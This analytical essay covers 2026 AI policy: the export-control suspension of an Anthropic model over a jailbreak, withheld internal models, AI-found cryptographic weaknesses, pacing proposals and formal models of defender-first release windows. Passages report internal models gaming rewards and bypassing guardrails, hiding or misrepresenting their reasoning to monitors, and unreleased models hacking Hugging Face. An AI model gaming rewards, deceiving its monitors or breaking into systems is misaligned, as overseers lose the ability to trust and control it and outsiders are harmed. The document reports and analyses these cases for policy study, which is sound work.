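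That section of the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Lutnick nevertheless required licences for two of them under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. He did so through an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for something the general rules do not cover. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to extend these controls to AI models and to access to them. Export lawyers doubted that the department had the authority. Customers use Fable 5 remotely, without receiving a copy, and experts cited by Dawn said the export rules do not cover remote access.

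There is a sound argument for giving a government some power of this kind. A developer loses money and customers by withdrawing a model, so it is a poor judge of whether its own product is safe enough. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The government may have secret intelligence about who is using a jailbreak, and if a serious one is spreading, a process that takes months is too slow. Kessler, however, told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

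In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. According to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026), the signatories of the open letter wanted rules made democratically with advice from industry and academia, time for companies to fix problems, and no more restriction than public safety requires.

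Members of Congress from both parties had similar concerns. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members asked Lutnick what evidence the department had, whether it had held other models to the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the 2018 act requires for new technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said none was necessary.

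A fixed process would also have made the decision easier to trust. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the shutdown. But Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that officials disliked Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer because they saw her as a "radical Democrat". Without published evidence or criteria, outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about security.

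A law could combine the two positions by letting officials suspend a model immediately for a few days, provided that they show the developer their evidence, have independent testers reproduce the jailbreak, and state what fix would end the suspension. In June the government had the power to act quickly but did not publicly meet any of these conditions.

The settlement relies instead on Anthropic's promises. The company agreed to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also agreed to report significant jailbreaks and misuse, share its threat intelligence before publishing it, take part in the clearinghouse and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic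 breaks its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it is to restrict a model while others offer comparable abilities. The shutdown therefore did little for security, but the government got a tighter classifier and a say in future releases. Its influence also extended beyond Anthropic to OpenAI, which on 26 June limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, delaying the full launch.

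Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary path. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael, a senior Pentagon official, was still presenting export controls as a way to control AI companies. Early government access is still formally voluntary, but a developer that declines it now risks losing its product overnight.

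## Models kept inside the laboratories in late 2026

The June export order took a model away from the public. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models that they had never released, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

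Some of the employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others doubted that researchers would ever learn to control such models and wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

The sources gave two technical reasons for concern. First, more capable models get better at cheating to earn their rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by bypassing safety guardrails. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

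Mills gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened. The most worried employees may have been the most willing to talk to a reporter. But they knew the models firsthand, and slower releases would cost their employers money.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

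### What the withheld models were doing

An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Mathematics is a good use for an unreleased model because anyone can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it.

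Developers also use their models to build better ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says AI companies have for years used models to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering training data. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor without human help, and the successor would do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this could increase the risk of people losing control. Withholding a model from customers may even help its developer build better models faster, by freeing computing power for that work.

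Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that unreleased OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent this.

### The cryptography disclosures

Computers on the internet use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to confirm the other computer's identity. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. The most common systems are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

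In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the NIST post-quantum standards were unaffected.

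Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA had issued its own warning three days earlier, urging operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

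Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production, so it made sense to publish them. It makes sense to withhold an attack when much of the internet depends on its target.

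### How long the repair takes

A software maker can patch an ordinary flaw, but these weaknesses are in the mathematics. The owners of affected systems have to replace the algorithm itself, and both sides of a connection must support the new one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists the main steps the NSA recommends to organisations: find out where they use public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that manage their keys and certificates, decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, and move their internet services to a newer security protocol.

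Otto and Martin report most of these target dates, and the two AI companies gave their own in the joint statement:

| Systems | Target for using post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, brought forward from several years out |
| Google's systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | 2030, brought forward from 2035 |
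| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. The remaining work will probably be harder, because it includes old equipment that nobody can update.

The migration period runs to the end of 2030, about 49 months after the joint statement. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag 4 to 7 months behind in hacking. If the lag in codebreaking is the same, anyone with enough computing power could have a model able to find these weaknesses before a seventh of the migration period had passed. The lag may be longer, since AISI was comparing released models and the discoveries came from unreleased ones. Even a 14-month lag, though, would leave some important systems exposed for almost three years.

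Migration also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. Only keeping the attack secret can protect that data, and the secrecy has to last as long as the data is sensitive, which could be decades for a diplomatic cable or a medical record.

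In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought it was the best possible time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its public-key algorithms.

There is also some doubt about the new algorithms. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. The attack is not practical, but Anthropic said it had become somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. Anthropic, OpenAI and the British agency all say the NSA's warning is separate from this research, though Otto presents it as a response. Moving to the new standards is still sensible, since experts already know of a real weakness in some of the old systems, but organisations should also make it easy to change algorithms again.

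### What two discoveries imply about secrecy

The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but secrecy is unreliable either way. If the weaknesses were the same, another laboratory with a similar model could probably find them too. If they were different, there may be more to find.

For a crude estimate of the risk, suppose that every laboratory that looks for a serious weakness has the same chance of finding one, and that all values of this chance are equally likely at the outset. After two successes in two attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, that the next laboratory succeeds. This is probably too high for most laboratories, because Anthropic and OpenAI have unusually strong models, and anyone who searched and found nothing would have had no reason to announce it.

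Announcing a discovery also helps others to repeat it, as Howard pointed out about GPT-2. Codebreakers now know there is something to find in cryptography in current use. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and gave them a further hint when he told people to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" needs replacing. But Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both accounts could be true if the weakness is in elliptic curves, or if it makes RSA easier to attack without breaking RSA-2048.

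The government could hardly have persuaded anyone to hurry without revealing that something was wrong. A vaguer warning would have helped attackers less, but also given system owners less reason to spend money.

Both companies treat secrecy as a temporary head start. They noted in the joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to keep looking for weaknesses and to begin repairs early. Publishing the methods at once could still do harm, because it would save adversaries the time needed to repeat the discovery.

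A result in theoretical computer science suggests that the two companies are about level in other fields too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The theorem means that no method can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

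Publishing on the same day makes the coincidence look greater than it was, since a company with a finished proof has a reason to publish as soon as its rival does. But OpenAI must at least have been close to a proof when Anthropic published. If either company had kept its model and proof secret, the theorem would still have become public that week. A dangerous discovery could spread just as quickly if only one company withheld it. The cryptographic methods stayed secret because both companies withheld them.

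### Less scrutiny and more concentrated power

A model that never leaves the company gets less outside scrutiny, because it gets only the tests that its developer chooses or allows. By contrast, within days of Fable 5's release, Amazon's researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and customers were complaining that it blocked harmless questions.

Secrecy about a model's discoveries causes a similar problem. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the experts who know about the cryptographic weaknesses have apparently had to promise secrecy, and risk losing access to further information if they speak. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had published one short statement without technical details. Hospitals and small businesses deciding which systems to replace first must rely on fragments of information.

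The second objection is that internal use concentrates power. Fortune (2026) quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser, who wrote in August that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to spread widely, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Sacks was arguing against mandatory testing and approval, which he expected to create long queues and disadvantage the United States against China. His objection is more persuasive against indefinite internal use than against testing, because many customers can use a model that passes testing, while a model kept inside a company serves only its owner and those its owner chooses to help.

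The cryptography case shows how valuable such a model could be. A few people at two companies and in government now know how to attack systems that everyone else uses. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so an undisclosed attack would be of obvious use to it. Soghoian notes that much of the cryptography community already regards the agency as a malicious actor. There is no evidence that the NSA has used the discoveries for spying. The British agency told bank customers not to worry, but foreign governments and people with reason to fear surveillance have less reason to feel reassured.

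The capability gap between unreleased and public models may also widen, even if companies keep their release delays constant. At the rate of progress in hacking that AISI estimated in February, a model six months ahead of the public ones can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long. If progress became twice as fast, a model with the same lead could complete tasks almost six times as long. Legislators and security teams who judged the danger by the models they could use would then increasingly underestimate it.

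### The case for keeping a model inside

These objections are weaker against a temporary delay. Outsiders cannot jailbreak an internal model, distil it through a public account or reach it with a customer's stolen password. Its developer can use it to look for weaknesses in software before attackers have an equivalent model, much as Anthropic's partners did earlier in the year through Project Glasswing.

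The public can also benefit from a model without using it directly. Mills reports that some people want frontier models to stay inside the companies, with outsiders given access through products for business, science and mathematics. This works best when customers can check what they receive. A mathematician can verify a proof and a programmer can test a patch, but a government buying strategic advice from a secret model has to take much more on trust.

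Once another developer releases an equivalent, most of the protection against misuse is gone, while the reduced scrutiny and concentrated power remain.

Withholding a model helps less from the start if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. A company can watch a few hundred employees more closely than millions of customers, but employees may give the model access to the company's most sensitive systems, including those used to train the next model. Anthropic and OpenAI recognised part of this problem in their joint statement, where they said they were strengthening the safeguards on their internal models, as well as their commercial ones, to stop them from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

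### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Some proposals would slow development before anyone decides whether to release a model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation to bring this about, including a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

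Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of both periods using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

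| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A delay can still be longer than the wait itself, because each late model also delays its successors. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

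Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped pacing might gain "even an extra year or two". They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. The actual delay could be even shorter, because Lifland assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement from January 2027, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count. Wallace and colleagues found the same weakness in judging each new open model against the last.

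Anthropic delayed its recent training run by six weeks, and Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. But Anthropic said the delay was meant to improve security, so the estimate is little help in judging whether it was worthwhile.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wants a pause instead. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by negotiations with China, but considers the waiting period a useful first step that gives companies practice in slowing down.

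Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough. A wait of two or three months would barely help if Lifland is right, but it could be valuable if Amodei is right, provided companies use the time to test the new model and strengthen their controls.

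The waiting period also has a narrow purpose. A company could still use the new model for codebreaking, mathematics or ordinary programming from the first day, and the model could break into another company's systems while doing that work.

### Evaluators and legal duties inside the companies

Amodei also wants frontier AI companies to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as the company describes. This is the most direct answer to the loss of scrutiny, because evaluators could examine a model that no customer will use. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

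Evaluators who discover a danger may have no power to stop it, and they may need the company's permission to publish what they find. In September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having the companies police themselves.

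Legal duties would be harder for a company to abandon. Under Amodei's outline, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could also block internal use or training that posed an unacceptable risk. It would follow a defined process meant to avoid the secretive judgement calls that critics saw in the suspension of Fable 5. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to make the decisions routine.

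Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with two further conditions Amodei sets, that states remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the rules. Liability alone is a poor safeguard against the worst accidents, since a company cannot pay for damage far greater than its value.

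A law also helps when two companies have similarly capable models. If Anthropic alone waits 90 days, OpenAI can use the time to get ahead, and Anthropic comes under pressure to shorten the wait. A law that binds both companies removes the pressure they put on each other, but not the pressure from companies abroad. The law would also give more power to the government, which may want some of a model's discoveries for itself. Evaluators who answered only to the government would therefore be a weaker check than evaluators who could also report to the public.

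## What formal models say about when a delay beats gating or open release

Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview for 63 days before the public got Claude Fable 5. Two papers from 2026 can be used to calculate whether such periods are long enough. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues study a race between a defender and an attacker who can get new abilities only from the developer's own releases. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey lets attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. In both papers, giving defenders a head start is the better choice under many assumptions, and its value depends heavily on how fast they make repairs. Neither paper includes a release like Fable 5, which anyone could buy but whose most dangerous abilities were blocked. Commey's equations can still be used to estimate roughly how such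 a release would compare.

### The older problem of disclosure deadlines

Both papers build on *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008), which models how long someone who knows of a software flaw should keep it secret. A coordinator sets a deadline for publishing the flaw, and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. The best deadline falls between immediate publication, which leaves users exposed, and indefinite secrecy, which gives the maker little reason to hurry.

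Commey's version has the same structure, but chosen defenders replace the software maker, and the danger is that attackers will get a substitute model rather than rediscover a single flaw.

The two new papers assume that defenders work at the same speed whether they have two months or two years, so a longer window always gives them a better chance of finishing in time. If real defenders put off work until a deadline approaches, both papers overstate the benefit of long windows. A developer could restore some deadline pressure by announcing the public release date early.

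Landolt and colleagues build on Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models software makers, their users and a hacker. Releasing an update protects the users who install it but shows the hacker where the flaw was. Canann found that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws, because such a hacker will attack whether or not anyone discloses. AI makes that search easy, so Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders no longer gain much of a lead by keeping individual flaws secret, but can still gain one by having a better model than the attacker.

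### Why an embargo gives defenders no lead

The developer moves first in Landolt and colleagues' game and commits to one of three policies:

- a public release, which gives the attacker and the defender the new model on the same day;
- a defender-first window, which gives it to the defender immediately and to the attacker some weeks later;
- an embargo, which keeps it from both of them for all 48 weeks of the game.

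The attacker and the defender then race over a small number of software flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users install the patch gradually over nine weeks, a pace based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. Each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users still unprotected.

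A step with a probability p of success each week takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, using the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview as the new model and Claude Opus 4.6 as the old one, gives these average times:

| Policy | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | Defender's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | −3.1 weeks |
| Embargo | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | −1.5 weeks |
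| Defender-first window | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | +1.5 weeks |

The last row assumes the window stays open until the attacker has finished. The table also leaves out attackers who wait for the patch and work backwards from it to an exploit.

An embargo slows both sides, but the attacker still finishes first because it has fewer steps to complete. Only the defender-first window gives the two sides different models. Landolt and colleagues call this difference a capability gap and find that it matters far more than how good the models are. When they gave both sides the same model and moved from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Total damage hardly changed, because faster patching roughly cancelled out the extra attacks. Keeping everyone on an older model would therefore help defenders little.

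The embargo result applies only if the developer leaves its model unused or restricts it to work other than defense, such as mathematics. A developer can also use a withheld model for defense, as Anthropic did when it searched open-source software with Mythos Preview before any partner had access. In the game, that counts as a defender-first window with one defender.

### The 24-week window for Mythos Preview

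Landolt and colleagues applied the game to the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. When the game included two flaws, the developer's best policy was to give defenders the model 24 weeks before attackers. This cut attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. A gap lasting the whole game would have lowered it only to 0.26.

The exact length of the best window means little, because it depends on how much a week's delay costs the developer. The researchers had no data on this, so they tried a range of costs and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. A higher cost shortens the window. The length also depends on the number of flaws, and with only one, the typical best window was 12 weeks. Nine weeks (63 days) passed between Anthropic's announcement and the release of Fable 5, which is shorter than either figure, although some partners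 had started several weeks earlier.

The success rates are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues got them from a panel of five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, each playing a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The panel used benchmark results and the models' system cards to estimate how often each model would complete each step in a week. It put the chance of writing an exploit at 14% for Opus 4.6 and 26% for Mythos Preview.

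The researchers tested the result by drawing 150 sets of rates from the spread of the panel's answers. A defender-first window was best in 95% of them. But the panel was five copies of one model, which probably share many mistakes, so the spread of their answers understates the uncertainty. Anthropic's Firefox test, in which working exploits rose from 2 to 181, suggests a much larger jump in exploit writing than the panel's near-doubling. A larger jump would make the best window longer.

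The rates of writing and testing patches influenced the outcome most. If that is right, a developer might improve safety more by paying people to test patches than by extending the delay.

The most doubtful assumption is that attackers have no substitute. They are assumed to use the old model until the developer releases the new one publicly, so a rival's release cannot shorten the window. But OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available within 18 days of Anthropic's announcement.

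### Whom restriction delays

Commey's model includes this competition. It has three groups: sophisticated attackers such as intelligence agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and a large, scattered population of defenders. While a developer restricts its AI model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers wait about 12.6 months on average (a rate of 0.95 per year) and defenders wait about 17 months (a rate of 0.70 per year).

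Restriction delays defenders more than sophisticated attackers if, and only if, the attackers obtain substitutes at a higher rate. This could easily happen, because an agency can steal a model, distil one or buy access through an intermediary, while a volunteer maintainer has to wait for a legal, affordable one. In the baseline case, attackers get their substitute about four and a half months earlier on average.

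At the same rates, the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). After one year, that is 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it now would increase defenders' expected capabilities a year later by more than those of sophisticated attackers.

This isn't enough to justify open release. Opportunists have almost no way to get a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full capability. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. Sophisticated attackers could gain more from release than opportunists would, despite being more likely to find a substitute, if they got enough extra use out of each copy.

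### When open release overtakes control

In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives the rate at which attackers must find substitutes before open release becomes better than controlled access:

λ* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

ρ is the discount rate, which measures how much less future harm counts than present harm. Commey sets it at 0.35 a year. θ is how much worse open release would be than control if sophisticated attackers could never get a substitute, divided by the total harm those attackers would do if they had the capability from the start.

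If θ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.35 × 0.8/0.2, or 1.4 a year, so open release is better if attackers would otherwise wait less than about 8.6 months on average. If θ is 0.6, the threshold drops to 0.525 a year, and open release is better if the average wait would be less than about 23 months. Nobody can measure θ to within 0.2, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for deciding whether to release a model.

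There may also be no threshold at which the better choice changes. If opportunists would do enough damage, or if being unable to recall the weights would be harmful enough, θ is at least 1, and control is better even when sophisticated attackers already have an equivalent. If the benefits of openness are large enough, θ is zero or negative, and open release is better however slowly attackers catch up.

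Restricting models can slow defenders without hindering the attacker they face. Commey describes a case from July, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Open release of the models that refused might have helped the investigators, but it would not have prevented the break-in, which came from inside another developer.

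### Which policies win in Commey's simulations

Commey's full model compares four policies:

- controlled access, which includes both invitation-only and ordinary hosted services;
- a defender-first window that ends with the release of safeguarded open weights;
- immediate release of open weights with safeguards;
- immediate release of open weights with almost no safeguards.

Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from open weights, but in the baseline case the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. They also reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%.

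Commey tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including how fast each group finds substitutes, how much opportunists misuse the model and how harmful irreversible release is. Each combination had one best policy. Commey then repeated the test with wider ranges for the inputs. For the wider ranges, the paper reports the share of combinations in which each of three policies was best, and the remaining share belongs to the defender-first window.

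| Policy | Share of settings won, reference ranges | Share won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal safeguards | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares are not probabilities, so the 43.6% figure does not mean that open weights have a 43.6% chance of being the best policy for the next model. The combinations are spread evenly over ranges that Commey chose, and nothing suggests that the real world is equally likely to be at any point in them. Widening the ranges raised controlled access's share from 18% to 32% without any new evidence about AI.

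Controlled access was the best option in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The speed at which attackers found substitutes had a smaller effect, with controlled access best in 25.3% of settings in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. So for a model like Mythos Preview, which gave engineers without security training a working exploit overnight, the number of new attackers it would create may matter more than how soon an intelligence agency could match it.

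In the baseline case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years had the best welfare score, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights came close at −1.112, and controlled access scored −1.459. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

### The chance that a 63-day head start succeeds

A defender-first window succeeds if a chosen defender has its protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as:

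μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

In this formula, μ is the rate at which chosen defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the window, with time measured in years. The first part is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if the window never closes. The second is the chance that one of them finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders take about 146 days on average. For a window of 63 days, τ is 0.173 years. With λ at 0.95 per year, the first factor is 2.5/3.45, or 72%, and the second is 45%. Multiplying them gives a 33% chance of success.

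The result depends heavily on how fast defenders work. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI in vulnerability research, collected repair records from several programmes. Two older automated testing systems provide useful middle cases because their records cover a fixed 90 days. OSS-Fuzz is built into the software owners' own routine, while syzbot sends reports in bulk to outside maintainers. The table converts each record into a rate and keeps λ at 0.95:

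| Evidence for the defenders' speed | μ | Chance of success in 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| 202 of 26,153 findings fixed in five months | 0.019 | 0.3% |
| syzbot: 26% of reports fixed within 90 days | 1.2 | 17% |
| Commey's baseline | 2.5 | 33% |
| OSS-Fuzz: 71% of reports fixed within 90 days | 5.0 | 54% |
| An average of two weeks to patch a flaw | 26 | 96% |

How quickly attackers can get a substitute makes less difference over such a short period. If they needed only two months on average, λ would be 6 and the baseline chance would fall from 33% to 23%. If they could never get one, the chance would rise only to 35%. Most baseline failures happen because the public release arrives before the repair is finished.

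Attackers' speed matters much more in a longer window. Over the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues favour, the baseline chance is 58% with λ at 0.95 and 29% with λ at 6. With λ at 6, even an unlimited window would barely raise the chance, because attackers usually win the race before the 24 weeks are up.

A λ of 0.95 is probably too low for open-weight substitutes. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models match closed models' scores on security benchmarks about eight months later. They also report that GLM-5.3 came out four months after partners got Mythos Preview, and that in Anthropic's comparison it built complete exploits in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's low scores had suggested that open-weight models would take longer to catch up at writing exploits. An average wait of four months means a λ of 3, which gives a 28% chance over 63 days.

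The formula assumes that attackers are as likely to get a substitute in the first week as in the thirtieth. That is reasonable for theft, which can happen at any time, but less so for a rival's model, which takes months to build and is unlikely to appear in the first few weeks unless the rival was already close.

### Why the repair rates differ so much

The lowest rate in the table, 0.019, is a pessimistic extreme. It comes from Garrity's count of 202 repairs among all 26,153 findings after five months. Anthropic's total includes suspected flaws that nobody has checked, and only about one in ten findings had reached a maintainer. The calculation also treats every finding as five months old, although Claude kept adding new ones.

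The rate is also a poor measure of Project Glasswing as a whole, because these findings mainly concerned open-source projects that Anthropic had searched from outside, while most of the partners were repairing their own software with paid staff. But users who depend on those open-source projects also wait while flaws are checked and reported, so that time should be counted along with the time after a maintainer receives a report.

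The highest rate is too optimistic, because Anthropic's two-week average covered only flaws that maintainers had already patched by May. The rate also leaves out the time users take to install a patch. If users install it at a steady pace over nine weeks, as in Landolt and colleagues' game, the average user waits about another month, and the chance of success falls from 96% to about 70%.

Commey chose the baseline of 2.5 for illustration, but it is realistic for commercial software. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, and the baseline implies a median of 101 days. The sample includes only flaws that makers fixed, so the true rate is somewhat lower.

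Some defenders are much faster. Chrome's developers took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports credited an AI system. That implies a rate of about 10 to 16 and a 77% to 89% chance of success.

By November, according to Lbath and colleagues, volunteer maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside firm had checked them, but only 5% of those it sent without that check. The two groups of flaws may differ in age and severity, so checking may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer that skips the check to report flaws sooner may gain less time than it expects.

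A constant rate also leaves out queues. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models an organisation that can process only a limited number of flaws at once, so a flood of discoveries creates a backlog and makes the organisation worse at sorting reports. A maintainer who can fix two flaws a week will clear ten reports in five weeks, but needs almost a year for a hundred. In Commey's formula, μ would fall as the AI model finds more flaws. A better AI model could then find more flaws, but each would be less likely to be fixed in time.

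### What happened to the partners' software

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the first statistical test of a defender-first window. It compares twelve Glasswing launch partners and IBM with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. The study measures how much each group's published vulnerabilities changed after the partners got Mythos Preview.

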